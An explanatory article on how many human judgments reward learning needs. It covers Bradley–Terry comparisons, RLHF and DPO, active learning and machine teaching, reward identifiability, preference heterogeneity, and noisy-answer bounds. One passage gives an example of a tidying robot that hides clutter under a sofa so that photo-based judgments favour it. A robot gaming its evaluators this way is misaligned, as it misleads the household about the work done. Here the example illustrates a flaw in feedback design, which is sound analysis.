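# How many human judgments are needed to pin down an intended behavior

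## What counts as a judgment and who chooses the questions

Learning from human feedback is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns what to do from people's answers about its behavior rather than from a rule written in advance. For example, a person picks the better of two summaries or marks a robot's movement as unacceptable, and a training procedure adjusts the system to fit. Collecting these answers takes a lot of work. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) reports that 48,940 annotators in 167 countries worked for more than two years to label roughly 15 million images for ImageNet, a collection that helped bring about modern image recognition. In medicine or robotics, a single answer can require an expert's time or a physical trial. How many answers a system needs before it does what people intended depends on the kind of question they answer, and a great deal on who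 picks the questions.

### Labels, comparisons and rewards

A judgment is one person's answer to one question about behavior. The question may ask for a label ("is this acceptable?") or a comparison ("which of these is better?"). *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) uses restaurants and films to show the difference. Suppose a viewer's liking for a film is a number, and the viewer likes every film above zero. A film at 10 and a film at 1,000 both get the label "liked", so only a comparison shows which one the viewer prefers. But a viewer who prefers one film to another may dislike both, so a comparison alone doesn't show where zero is.

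A reward function gives each behavior a score meant to match what people want. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses what to do or say. For a language model, it is the probability of each possible response to a given prompt. Different reward functions can lead to the same policy, since adding ten points to every behavior's score doesn't change any choice between behaviors.

The hypothesis class is the set of reward functions or policies that the learner can choose from, for instance every reward function that is a weighted sum of ten measured quantities. When people answer reliably, each judgment rules out the members of the class that are inconsistent with it. If no member matches what people want, the learner cannot find the right reward function or policy, however many people answer.

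### From comparisons to a trained model

People are not perfectly consistent, and most work on comparisons handles this with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two behaviors, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give A a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives it 73%, and a difference of 5 gives it 99.3%. Because the probability depends only on the difference, no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level of the reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point this out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, their survey for statisticians.

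Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this formula to language models. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons of its responses and fit a reward model, a network that outputs one score per response, to make the observed choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. Finally, they train the policy to produce responses that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the model they started with. RLHF is now one part of post-training, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where an automatic check can supply the reward.

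Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the penalized training goal in RLHF and solved it for the reward. The reward of a response equals a term that depends only on the prompt, plus a constant times the logarithm of a ratio, the response's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the starting model. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the prompt term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and developers can fit the policy to the comparisons directly. DPO saves a stage of training and much computation, but it still learns from human comparisons, so the question of how many are needed remains.

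### Three ways of choosing the questions

Suppose a machine has 1,000 volume settings, ordered from quiet to loud, and a person accepts every setting up to some cutoff and rejects everything louder. A learner must label each setting correctly as accepted or rejected. The learner is told that a cutoff exists but not where it is, so there are 1,001 possibilities, counting the cases where the person accepts everything or nothing.

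In passive learning, the questions are drawn at random or come from a list fixed in advance. The learner cannot be sure of every label until it has seen both the loudest acceptable setting and the quietest unacceptable one. If it draws settings at random without repeats, it needs 995 labels, nearly all of the settings, to have a 99% chance of having seen both.

In active learning, the learner chooses each question based on earlier answers. It can start in the middle of the list. If the person accepts setting 500, every quieter setting is also acceptable, and the learner moves on to the louder half. Each answer halves the remaining possibilities, so 10 answers are enough. Kane and colleagues describe a version that first checks the two ends of the list and needs at most log₂ n + 2 labels for n points, or about 12 here.

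In machine teaching, someone who already knows the target chooses the examples. The teacher shows the learner the loudest acceptable setting and the one just above it, with their labels, which determine every other label. Two examples would be enough even for a million settings. The teaching dimension of a class is the fewest examples a teacher needs to single out its hardest target from the rest of the class.

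*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) works through the same problem on a continuous line, where the learner must place the cutoff to within 0.001 of the line's length. This takes on the order of 1,000 labels if the examples are random, about 10 if the learner chooses them, and 2 if a teacher who knows the cutoff chooses them. The paper also notes that teachers often need examples because they can't simply state the target. A geologist who sorts rocks without hesitation can pick good specimens for a student, but can't convey the boundary between rock types directly.

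The drop from 1,000 to 10 depends heavily on the example. The settings lie in a single order, so one answer determines the labels of hundreds of other settings, and the person never makes a mistake. Richer classes or noisier answers can reduce or eliminate this drop.

### Tolerance, failure and bounds

Few applications need every label to be right, so theorists state the goal with two numbers. The error tolerance ε is how much error the learner is allowed, and the failure probability δ is the chance that it misses that target because of unlucky questions or answers. In the standard form that Zhu gives for labels, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a rule whose error rate is within ε of that of the best rule in the class.

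The volume settings show how the error tolerance (ε) and the failure probability (δ) affect the number of labels needed. Suppose the learner may get up to 1% of the settings wrong (ε = 0.01) and may miss that target 5% of the time (δ = 0.05), and that random draws can repeat. After n labels, the learner can miss its target only if no draw has landed on the ten settings just below the cutoff, or none on the ten just above. Each of these events has probability 0.99ⁿ, and their sum falls below 5% at 368 labels. Halving the tolerance to 0.5% roughly doubles the count, to 736, while cutting the failure probability tenfold, to 0.5%, raises it only to 597. In the theory, tightening the error tolerance commonly adds more labels than reducing the failure probability by the same factor.

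An upper bound is a number of judgments that some method never needs to exceed. Binary search gives an upper bound of 10 for finding the exact cutoff. A lower bound is a number that no method can go below. Nine yes-or-no answers can form at most 2⁹ = 512 different patterns, too few to tell 1,001 cutoffs apart, so 10 is also a lower bound. This bound covers learners that pick their questions without knowing the target. A teacher needs only two examples because the choice of which two settings to show is itself information about the cutoff.

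For most problems nobody knows the exact number, so results give bounds on how it grows. A count is O(d) if it is at most some constant times d, and Ω(d) if it is at least some constant times d. If a count is O(d), doubling d doubles its upper bound. The notation leaves out the constant, so 2d judgments and 200d judgments are both O(d), though the second is 100 times as many.

Many of these bounds use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a hypothesis class, which is the size of the largest set of items that the class can label in every possible way. For cutoffs on a line, it is 1. A single setting can fall on either side of the cutoff, so it can receive either label. With two settings, no cutoff accepts the louder one and rejects the quieter one, so one of the four labelings never occurs. Under passive learning, the number of labels grows in proportion to the VC dimension, apart from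 logarithmic factors, and as a power of 1/ε. For cutoffs and a person who makes no mistakes, Zhu gives a passive count of Ω(1/ε) and an active count of O(log(1/ε)).

### A tidying robot

For example, the behavior of a robot that tidies a home might be described by d = 10 features, such as how many objects it puts away, how many it breaks, how long it takes, and how much noise it makes. Its reward is a weighted sum of these features. The household has weights in mind but cannot write them down, so the robot has to infer them from answers to comparisons such as "Would you rather it finished sooner or made less noise?"

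Multiplying all ten weights by the same positive number does not change how behaviors rank, so the robot's choices depend only on the direction of the weight vector w in ten-dimensional space. The goal is to find that direction to within 0.1 radian, or about 6 degrees. For any two behaviors A and B, let x be the list of A's features minus B's, scaled so that x has length at most 1. A has a higher reward than B exactly when the weighted sum w·x is positive.

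A comparison therefore cuts the space of directions along a flat surface (a plane in three dimensions, a hyperplane in ten) that passes through the origin at right angles to x. Directions on one side favor A and directions on the other favor B, so a reliable answer rules out every direction on one side. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) bases its method on this geometry. The method constructs hypothetical pairs of behaviors from scratch, so it can place the next cut near the center of the remaining region.

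With only two features, the possible directions form a circle, and each well-chosen comparison halves the part of it that could contain the true direction. After five comparisons, the remaining arc is 0.196 radian wide, so its midpoint is within 0.1 radian of the true direction. With ten features, the direction can be wrong in nine independent ways, and the number of comparisons needed rises with the number of ways.

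Who chooses the pairs also affects how much each answer narrows the possibilities. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) considers a household robot with the same kind of reward and measures progress in bits, where each bit halves the remaining region of possible weights. A robot that picks its own pairs does not know which answer it will get, so it gains at most one bit per question on average. A teacher who knows the weights can pick a pair whose answer removes three quarters of the region, which is two bits.

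Other kinds of feedback fit the same geometry. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) covers six types, including comparisons, numerical ratings, corrections and demonstrations. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) translates several of these into comparisons. Someone who presses an emergency stop prefers the halted motion to its continuation, and someone who corrects a movement prefers the corrected version. Each of these gives one cut. A demonstration gives many, because the person preferred it to every alternative, and in the paper's simulations five demonstrations narrowed the weights more than five comparisons did. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed the weights more, because they can cover all pairs of behaviors. A count of judgments is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what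 kind they are.

The arithmetic for the robot also applies to language models. Liu and colleagues write a reward model as a weighted sum of the features that the language model computes for a prompt and a response. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 of these features, compared with the robot's ten. Developers usually train the features as well as the weights, so the weighted sum is a simplification.

Because real answers are noisy, the length of w also matters. We call this length the reward scale B and set B = 5 for the robot. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the clearest possible comparison, with x of length 1 in the direction of w, has a reward difference of 5, and the household gives the expected answer 99.3% of the time. People answer least reliably on the comparisons that would settle the last few degrees of w's direction. Testing the direction to within 0.1 radian, for example, requires an x almost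 at right angles to w. The reward difference is then at most about 0.5, and the household gives the expected answer at most about 62% of the time.

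## Deciding what must be pinned down

The number of comparisons needed depends on the goal developers set for the tidying robot, and finding the direction of the household's weights to within 0.1 radian is one of several they could choose. Suppose the robot has 16 cleaning routines, and the household could rank them in any order, without ties, and answers reliably. Finding the best routine takes 15 comparisons, because each one eliminates a single routine. Finding the full ranking takes at least 45, because 44 answers have fewer possible combinations than the roughly 21 trillion possible rankings.

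Looser goals need fewer comparisons. The robot can be sure of a routine from the top quarter after 12 comparisons, because the winner so far then has at least 12 routines below it. If a 5% risk of missing the top quarter is acceptable, 7 comparisons among 8 randomly drawn routines are enough. With a million routines, keeping the risk to 5% takes only 10 comparisons, while finding the single best routine takes 999,999.

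### Targets from strict to loose

The strictest target is the exact reward, including its absolute level and scale. A looser target is the reward up to changes that don't affect any choice, such as doubling every value. The next three targets, each looser than the last, are the full ranking of behaviors, the best policy, and any policy whose reward is within some tolerance of the best.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a precise test for whether a kind of data is sufficient for an intended use. Even unlimited data usually leave several reward functions that fit equally well. But the data are sufficient if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also lead to the same result in that use. For example, someone who only wants the best policy can ignore ambiguity among reward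 functions that share a best policy.

The 0.1 radian tolerance on the robot's weights implies a tolerance on its policy. If the weights are off by that angle, the robot will sometimes pick the worse of two behaviors. Because feature differences have length at most 1 and the true weight vector has length 5, each such mistake reduces the household's reward by at most 5 × sin(0.1), or about 0.5 units.

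The target also depends on where the robot will work. In a home with nothing breakable, every available behavior breaks zero objects, so the weight on breakage never affects a choice and the robot has nine weights to learn instead of ten. The household can't teach the robot the weight on breakage by comparing behaviors in that home, however many comparisons it answers. If the robot later moves to a house full of glassware, it will have to guess how much weight to give breakage.

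### What no number of comparisons settles

When every comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, the comparisons can't determine the absolute level of the reward for any prompt. Suppose two responses to a medical question have rewards of 2 and 1, and two responses to a legal question have rewards of 0 and −3. Adding 10 to both legal rewards gives 10 and 7. The comparison probabilities and the best response to each question stay the same, but the worst legal response now outscores the best medical one. A developer who withholds every response below a fixed score could therefore make different decisions under the two reward functions.

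*Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), a review of the statistical theory, uses a graph that joins two items if people have compared them to explain when comparisons determine rewards. If the graph is connected, the rewards are determined up to an additive constant, which can be fixed by a convention such as making them sum to zero. If people only compare responses to the same prompt, the graph splits into a separate piece for each prompt, each with its own unknown constant. A reward model that uses the same features for every prompt can still produce scores that are comparable across prompts, but this assumes that the same weights apply to every prompt.

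Reliable answers about which outcome is better can also leave open how much better it is. Suppose the robot can leave a dirty glass alone or try to wash it, and washing breaks the glass half the time. The household prefers a clean glass to a dirty one and a dirty one to a broken one. Rewards of 1.5, 1 and 0 fit these answers, and so do rewards of 10, 1 and 0. With the first set, washing has an expected reward of 0.75, so the robot should leave the glass alone. With the second, the expected reward is 5, so it should wash the glass. Repeating the ranking, however many times, would not show which set is right.

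The robot could ask about the gamble directly: "Would you rather I left the glass or took an even chance of cleaning or breaking it?" If the household's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the robot could also learn from their inconsistency. The household would choose the clean glass over the dirty one 62% of the time in the first case and 99.99% of the time in the second, so the robot could infer the size of the difference from how often the household gives each answer. Skalse and colleagues show that, for this reason, noisy comparisons can determine more about a reward than reliable ones, provided that the comparisons can be repeated without limit and the noise has exactly the assumed form.

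Reliable answers are more informative when the robot can vary its features freely. By asking questions such as whether the household would accept slightly more noise for slightly less time, it can find the direction of the weights to any precision. But reliable answers never reveal the reward scale, B = 5. The scale doesn't affect the robot's choices, though it does affect the policy in RLHF, where doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

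### Which reward changes each kind of data leaves undetected

Skalse and colleagues derive such results for tasks with many steps. At each step, the system is in a state s, takes an action a and arrives in a state s′, and the reward R(s, a, s′) may depend on all three. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ per step. One change that often goes undetected is potential shaping, which replaces the reward with

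R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. For example, the robot might earn a bonus on entering the kitchen and pay it back on leaving. Over a complete run, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state. All runs from the same start therefore shift by the same amount, and the best policy doesn't change.

Another such change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action. Suppose that when the robot places a cup on a shelf, the cup stays 90% of the time and falls 10% of the time. Rewards of 1 for staying and −9 for falling average to zero, as do rewards of 0 for both. A person who cares only about the average would place cups the same way under either reward function.

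| Data, in unlimited supply | Changes to the reward that stay undetected |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of runs | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Exact total reward of each complete run | Potential shaping with zero potential at every start; rewards for unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping with the same potential at every start; rewards for unreachable steps |
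| Preferences between gambles over complete runs | As for noisy comparisons of complete runs, plus multiplying all rewards by a positive number |
| Reliable comparisons of complete runs | At least the same changes as for gambles, and possibly more |
| The full policy of a person who chooses better actions more often | Potential shaping; moving reward between the outcomes of an action |
| The full policy of a person who takes every optimal action and no others | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |

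Comparing fragments determines so much because a person can compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose total reward is zero by definition. This fixes the absolute level of reward, which comparisons between two responses to the same prompt cannot determine.

An undetected change that is harmless in one environment can do harm in another. If the robot moves to a home with a wobbly shelf, where half the cups fall, placing a cup there is worth −4 under the first reward function and still 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the data can't reveal whether reward has moved between outcomes, the learned reward may imply any expected value wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones. The result depends on letting rewards vary with the outcome of an action. It applies to demonstrations, but a person can supply the missing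 information by comparing a run in which the cup falls with one in which it stays.

Mixing kinds of data can also help. Skalse and colleagues prove that if each of two sources detects some change that the other misses, combining them leaves less undetected than using either alone. But in a single environment, most sources miss similar changes, and the researchers expect more from data gathered in several environments.

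### Separating goals from mistakes

These results assume a known link between what people want and how they act. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behavior and includes all the person's skills, biases and errors. Even an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation sees only the behavior that the two produce together.

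Someone who leaves glasses at the edge of a table may like them there, or may want them safe and be careless. Every reward function fits every policy if the planner, which turns a reward function into behavior, is strange enough. A planner could produce the observed behavior whatever the reward function, even if the person wants nothing. Or the person could be perfectly rational and want only to do whatever they do. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show how badly a robot could do without knowing the reward function. Whatever policy the robot follows, some reward function makes its shortfall from the best policy at least half as large as the worst possible shortfall.

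When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. A short addition to a program for the person's behavior can produce either of the degenerate explanations above, so both are close to the shortest possible. Reversing the sign of both the true reward function and the planner's response to it also leaves behavior unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a person who pursues a goal sensibly from one who wants the opposite and reliably chooses badly.

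The authors also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is much longer than the degenerate ones. They point to experiments in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to specify the size of this bias and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the sign reversal doesn't depend on this conjecture and is enough to show that simplicity can't identify the reward.

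Answers to comparisons are behavior too, and a household that answers every question backwards gives the same answers as one with opposite wishes. Observing people in more environments reduces other kinds of ambiguity but doesn't necessarily resolve this one. The Bradley–Terry model rules out backwards answering by assuming that people choose the better behavior more often than not. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions, because observation alone can't supply them. They note that people often agree about one another's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. They hope that a small set of assumptions, with enough data, would determine the rest.

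Assuming that people usually choose the better behavior means counting their systematic mistakes as preferences. If the household judges tidiness from photographs and the robot has pushed the clutter under the sofa, more comparisons only strengthen the wrong conclusion that the household wants clutter hidden there.

### When the Bradley–Terry model is false

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, examine when a Bradley–Terry model can reproduce the observed share of answers that favor each item in a pair. It can if developers draw the preferred and rejected responses for each prompt independently of each other. If developers instead create the preferred response by editing the rejected one, the model may not fit.

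Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no Bradley–Terry model fits, training still converges, as data accumulate, to the model whose predicted probabilities are closest on average to the real ones. Closeness here is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so the learned reward depends on which pairs the developers collected.

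Suppose two thirds of answers favor A over B, two thirds favor B over C, and two thirds favor C over A. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives all three the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. If the data contain almost no comparisons between A and C, the best fit ranks A above B and B above C. It predicts that people choose A over C 80% of the time, although they actually do so a third of the time.

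Pukdee and colleagues tested this by training networks on simulated comparisons that followed the Bradley–Terry model and on ones that violated it but had the same best-fitting rewards. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in predicted preference probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the data that followed the model. On the data that violated it, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points, although the learned rewards approached the best fit in both cases.

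### Disagreement among people

A cycle like the one above can appear even when each person's answers are consistent. It appears if a third of people rank the items A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Pooling answers from different people can therefore make the Bradley–Terry model false.

Pooling answers also hides why people disagree. If anonymous answers split evenly between two behaviors, everyone may be choosing at random, half the people may always prefer one behavior and half the other, or everyone may consider the two equal and choose only because the form requires it. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that no number of anonymous forced choices can distinguish these cases. Each case calls for a different response. Developers might average out random noise, personalize the system for lasting disagreement, or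 let it ask for clarification when people see no clear winner.

Asking the same person twice separates random answers from lasting disagreement. People who choose at random contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, whereas people split into two firm camps disagree only with the other camp. Letting people abstain shows how many have no preference. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues combined 512 anonymous answers with 2 to 64 repeated pairs and the same number of answers with an abstain option, and found that only all three together reliably identified the right response. At the separation between cases used in the simulations and a 5% failure probability, their mathematical guarantee requires far more data for a single question, about 36,000 anonymous answers, 9,100 repeated pairs and 570 answers with an abstain option.

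If the groups disagree, developers must decide what a single policy should aim for. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues for maximizing the average reward across groups and shows that pooled comparisons can favor a different policy. In one example, everyone gives the first response a reward of 0.5. 90% of people slightly prefer the second response and give it 1, while the other 10% find it offensive and give it −10. The second response has a lower average reward (−0.1), but it wins 56% of comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, so DPO, which fits a policy directly to pooled comparisons, favors it. In another example, adding a third response that is nobody's favorite reverses DPO's ranking of the first two. According to the paper, even minimal information about the annotators improves the result, and full feedback from every group makes it possible to learn the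 best single policy.

Developers may also want to discover the groups from the answers. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that comparisons of two responses are not enough for this in general, while rankings of three or more can identify people's hidden preferences. For example, suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, all six orders are equally common. Every two-way comparison splits evenly in both populations, but everyone in the first ranks B in the middle, compared with a third of people in the second.

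Rankings of three items also require assumptions, because some populations that rank four items differently give identical answers to every question about three. With strong enough assumptions, though, two-way comparisons can suffice. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that if a population has exactly two groups, each following its own Bradley–Terry model, the comparison probabilities determine both groups' rewards except in a vanishingly small set of special cases. People must compare enough items for this to work. Four items give six comparison probabilities for seven unknowns (three reward differences per group and the groups' relative size), while five items give ten probabilities for nine unknowns. A dataset with only two responses per prompt gives one probability per prompt, so it can separate the groups only if the model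 also assumes some connection between prompts.

The 2026 survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes extensions of DPO that estimate which group each person belongs to while training a separate policy for each group.

### How much communication agreement requires

Suppose that people and AI systems must instead agree with one another. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies N agents, some human and some artificial, who exchange messages about M tasks. Each task has an objective that assigns a value between 0 and 1 to every possible state of the world, and the agents may start with different beliefs about which state is the true one. They succeed on a task when every two agents' expected values differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ. Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, any method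 of communication needs

Ω(M · N² · log(1/ε))

bits. The factor N² reflects the number of pairs that must agree. If the number of agents doubles, this minimum quadruples, while doubling the number of tasks only doubles it. Tightening the tolerance is much cheaper, since going from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.01 also only doubles it.

The bound holds even for perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power and error-free messages. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that developers should seek agreement on a small set of objectives. Nayebi also proves a larger minimum for a narrower class of methods, which limit how much each bit can shift an agent's beliefs and prescribe how the agents reach a common starting point. This minimum includes an added term proportional to the number of possible states, which can be enormous in realistic tasks.

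Nayebi relates the messages to the preferences, ratings and safety flags that people supply in RLHF. But ordinary RLHF doesn't require raters to agree or to exchange messages until their expectations match. They answer separately, and the reward model fits their pooled answers, so the bound doesn't give a minimum number of comparisons for ordinary RLHF. Even if all the agents agree, they could agree on the wrong value.

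For one household and one robot with a single task, the bound is of order log(1/ε) and doesn't depend on the number of features. The bound is also worst-case, so it guarantees only that some problems are this hard. If the same ten weights determine what the household wants in every task, answers about one task help with the others, and the number of comparisons need not grow in proportion to M.

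## Counting the alternatives that answers must separate

Once developers have fixed a target, the counting argument from the volume settings gives a lower bound for any set of alternatives. The learner draws one conclusion from each sequence of answers, and n yes-or-no answers can form at most 2ⁿ sequences. If the target is one of M alternatives and each calls for a different conclusion, then 2ⁿ must be at least M, or

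n ≥ log₂ M.

Choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't lower this minimum, because those answers already determine the next question. Accepting some risk of failure barely lowers it either. A learner that may fail with probability δ needs at least log₂((1 − δ)M) answers, so allowing it to fail half the time lowers the minimum by one answer.

### When halving reaches the minimum

Binary search for the volume cutoff reaches the minimum because the middle setting always splits the remaining cutoffs almost evenly. Comparisons of cleaning routines don't split the alternatives evenly, so finding the household's favorite of 16 takes 15 comparisons, although log₂ 16 is only 4. The question "Is your favorite among the first eight?" would eliminate eight at once, and four such questions would be enough. But the household could hardly answer it without comparing the routines in its head,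 and the minimum doesn't include that work.

Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, analyzed the rule of always asking the question that splits the remaining alternatives most evenly. The rule needs at most a constant times log₂ M questions under two conditions. First, some mix of questions must have "yes" and "no" as the right answer about equally often, whichever alternative is true. Second, it must be possible to move from any question to any other in small steps, each of which changes the right answer for only a few alternatives. Any such path from a question where most alternatives imply "yes" to one where most imply "no" must then include a question that splits them nearly evenly. For example, if the person is sure to accept the quietest volume setting and reject the loudest, 999 cutoffs remain, and Nowak's theorem guarantees success within 18 questions, though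 binary search takes 10. In richer classes, there may be no question that splits the alternatives evenly.

Even when a halving question exists, people may be unable to answer it. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes how this caused Lang and Baum's 1992 attempt to train a neural network to recognize handwritten digits to fail. The algorithm typically asked people to classify something like a blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and their answers were very inconsistent. Kane and colleagues cite the same experiment as a reason to study comparisons, which people can answer, even though arbitrary questions would need fewer answers in theory.

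### Counting directions within a tolerance

The tidying robot's weights can point in infinitely many directions, so no finite number of answers can single out one of them exactly. If we allow a tolerance ε, the number of alternatives to count becomes finite. This number is the covering number N(ε), the smallest number of directions such that every possible direction lies within ε of at least one of them.

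Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis (1990), in *Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries*, proved that log₂ N(ε) questions, rounded up, are necessary and sufficient for a learner that doesn't choose at random and may ask any yes-or-no question. With fewer questions, the learner can reach fewer than N(ε) conclusions, so some direction is too far from all of them. With enough questions, it can list N(ε) representative directions and repeatedly ask which half of the list contains one close enough to the target. The result holds for any measure of distance. The lower bound also applies to comparisons, which are a kind of yes-or-no question, but the upper bound may not, because a household that can't write down its weights can't say which half of a list they are in.

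For the robot, the directions within 0.1 radian of a given direction form a small cap on a sphere in ten-dimensional space. With d features, a cap of radius ε covers this share of the sphere:

∫₀^ε sin^(d−2) φ dφ / ∫₀^π sin^(d−2) φ dφ.

For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, each cap covers about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sphere, so covering the whole sphere takes at least 7.8 billion caps. After 32 answers, the robot has at most 4.3 billion possible conclusions, whose caps cover no more than 55% of the sphere, so it needs at least 33 answers. The minimum may be somewhat higher, because caps must overlap to leave no gaps.

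With d features and a tolerance of ε radians, the share shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^(d−1), so the minimum number of answers grows in proportion to d·log(1/ε). At a tolerance of 0.1 radian, the minimum is 5 answers for two features, 33 for ten and 67 for twenty. With ten features, it rises to 42 at a tolerance of 0.05 radian and 63 at 0.01. Mirenzi and Admoni also found linear growth with the number of features in simulations with 10 to 30 features. A robot that chose its own pairs needed about 1.6 comparisons per feature to reach a looser target, an average cosine of 0.8 between the weights it considered possible and the true ones.

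For a reward model with 4,096 features, like the one built on LLaMA 7B, the minimum at 0.1 radian is about 13,600 reliable answers. All these figures assume that every direction is equally plausible at the start. Prior knowledge can reduce them considerably.

### Random errors

When answers can be wrong, the learner can't simply discard every alternative that conflicts with one. Suppose each answer is wrong with the same probability p, independently of the others. The answers then reflect both the target and the pattern of errors, and the pattern takes up part of the information. That part is the binary entropy,

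H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which leaves at most 1 − H(p) bits per answer about the target. Engineers call this the capacity of a noisy channel. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* uses the same comparison: *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) treats a search among n items as sending log₂ n bits through such a channel.

| Chance that an answer is wrong | Most bits per answer | Approximate minimum for 33 bits |
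|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 33 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 46 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 62 |
| 16% | 0.37 | 90 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 120 |
| 27% | 0.16 | 210 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 1,100 |

When a person's error rate is near 50%, halving their edge over chance roughly quadruples the number of judgments needed. A fixed error rate is a simplification, since under the Bradley–Terry model people make more errors on pairs with nearly equal rewards.

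Repeating each question and taking the majority answer is a simple way to handle errors, but it takes many questions. At 27% error, the robot would have to ask each of 33 questions 37 times, or 1,221 times in all, to have a 95% chance of getting every majority right. Nowak describes a better method that gives each alternative a weight. After every answer, it raises the weights of the alternatives that fit and lowers the rest, but never eliminates any outright. Under the same conditions as before, the number of questions again grows only in proportion to log₂ M.

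For searching a sorted list of n items, Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, found the count that is both necessary and sufficient, up to a factor that approaches 1 as the list grows:

(1 − δ) log₂ n / (1 − H(p)) + 2 log₂(1/δ) / ((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p)).

The first term is the number of answers needed to locate the item, and the second is the number needed to become confident about its position. With 1,001 items, a 27% error rate and a 5% failure probability, the terms are about 60 and 13, for a total of 73 answers. If every answer were correct, 10 would be enough.

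### How often annotators agree

The 27% figure is close to a measured rate of disagreement between people, which is different from the rate at which each person makes errors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, reports that the people who labeled its training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If two people make independent errors, each with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − p)² + p². Agreement of 72.6% therefore implies an error rate of about 16%, and at that rate the robot would need at least about 90 answers instead of 210.

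More recent agreement rates vary widely with the question. In *GDPval* (2025), experts compared pieces of professional work and agreed 71% of the time. Under the same assumption, each expert errs about 18% of the time, so a comparison carries at most a third of a bit. The average comparison took over an hour, so one bit took more than three hours of expert time. In *MKA* (2026), experts checked work against objective pass-or-fail criteria, such as computed values and required fields, and pairs of raters agreed 99.8% of the time. Such answers carry almost a full bit, but someone first has to turn the intended behavior into objective criteria.

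People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. If errors were independent, an error rate of about 20% per judgment would produce the overall figure, though 75 comparisons are too few to estimate it precisely.

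These conversions assume that each question has one right answer and that people err independently, and both assumptions can fail. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found conflicting preferences in over 30% of examples across two datasets. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as the length or complexity of a response, or ambiguous prompts. People who want different things can disagree without anyone making an error. Errors are also not independent when people share a misconception, which can lead them to agree on a wrong answer.

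Published agreement can also depend on which answers the developers kept. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues included all annotations and found kappas of 0.27 and 0.39 in their two datasets. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after the developers collected up to five ratings per response and kept the three that agreed most.

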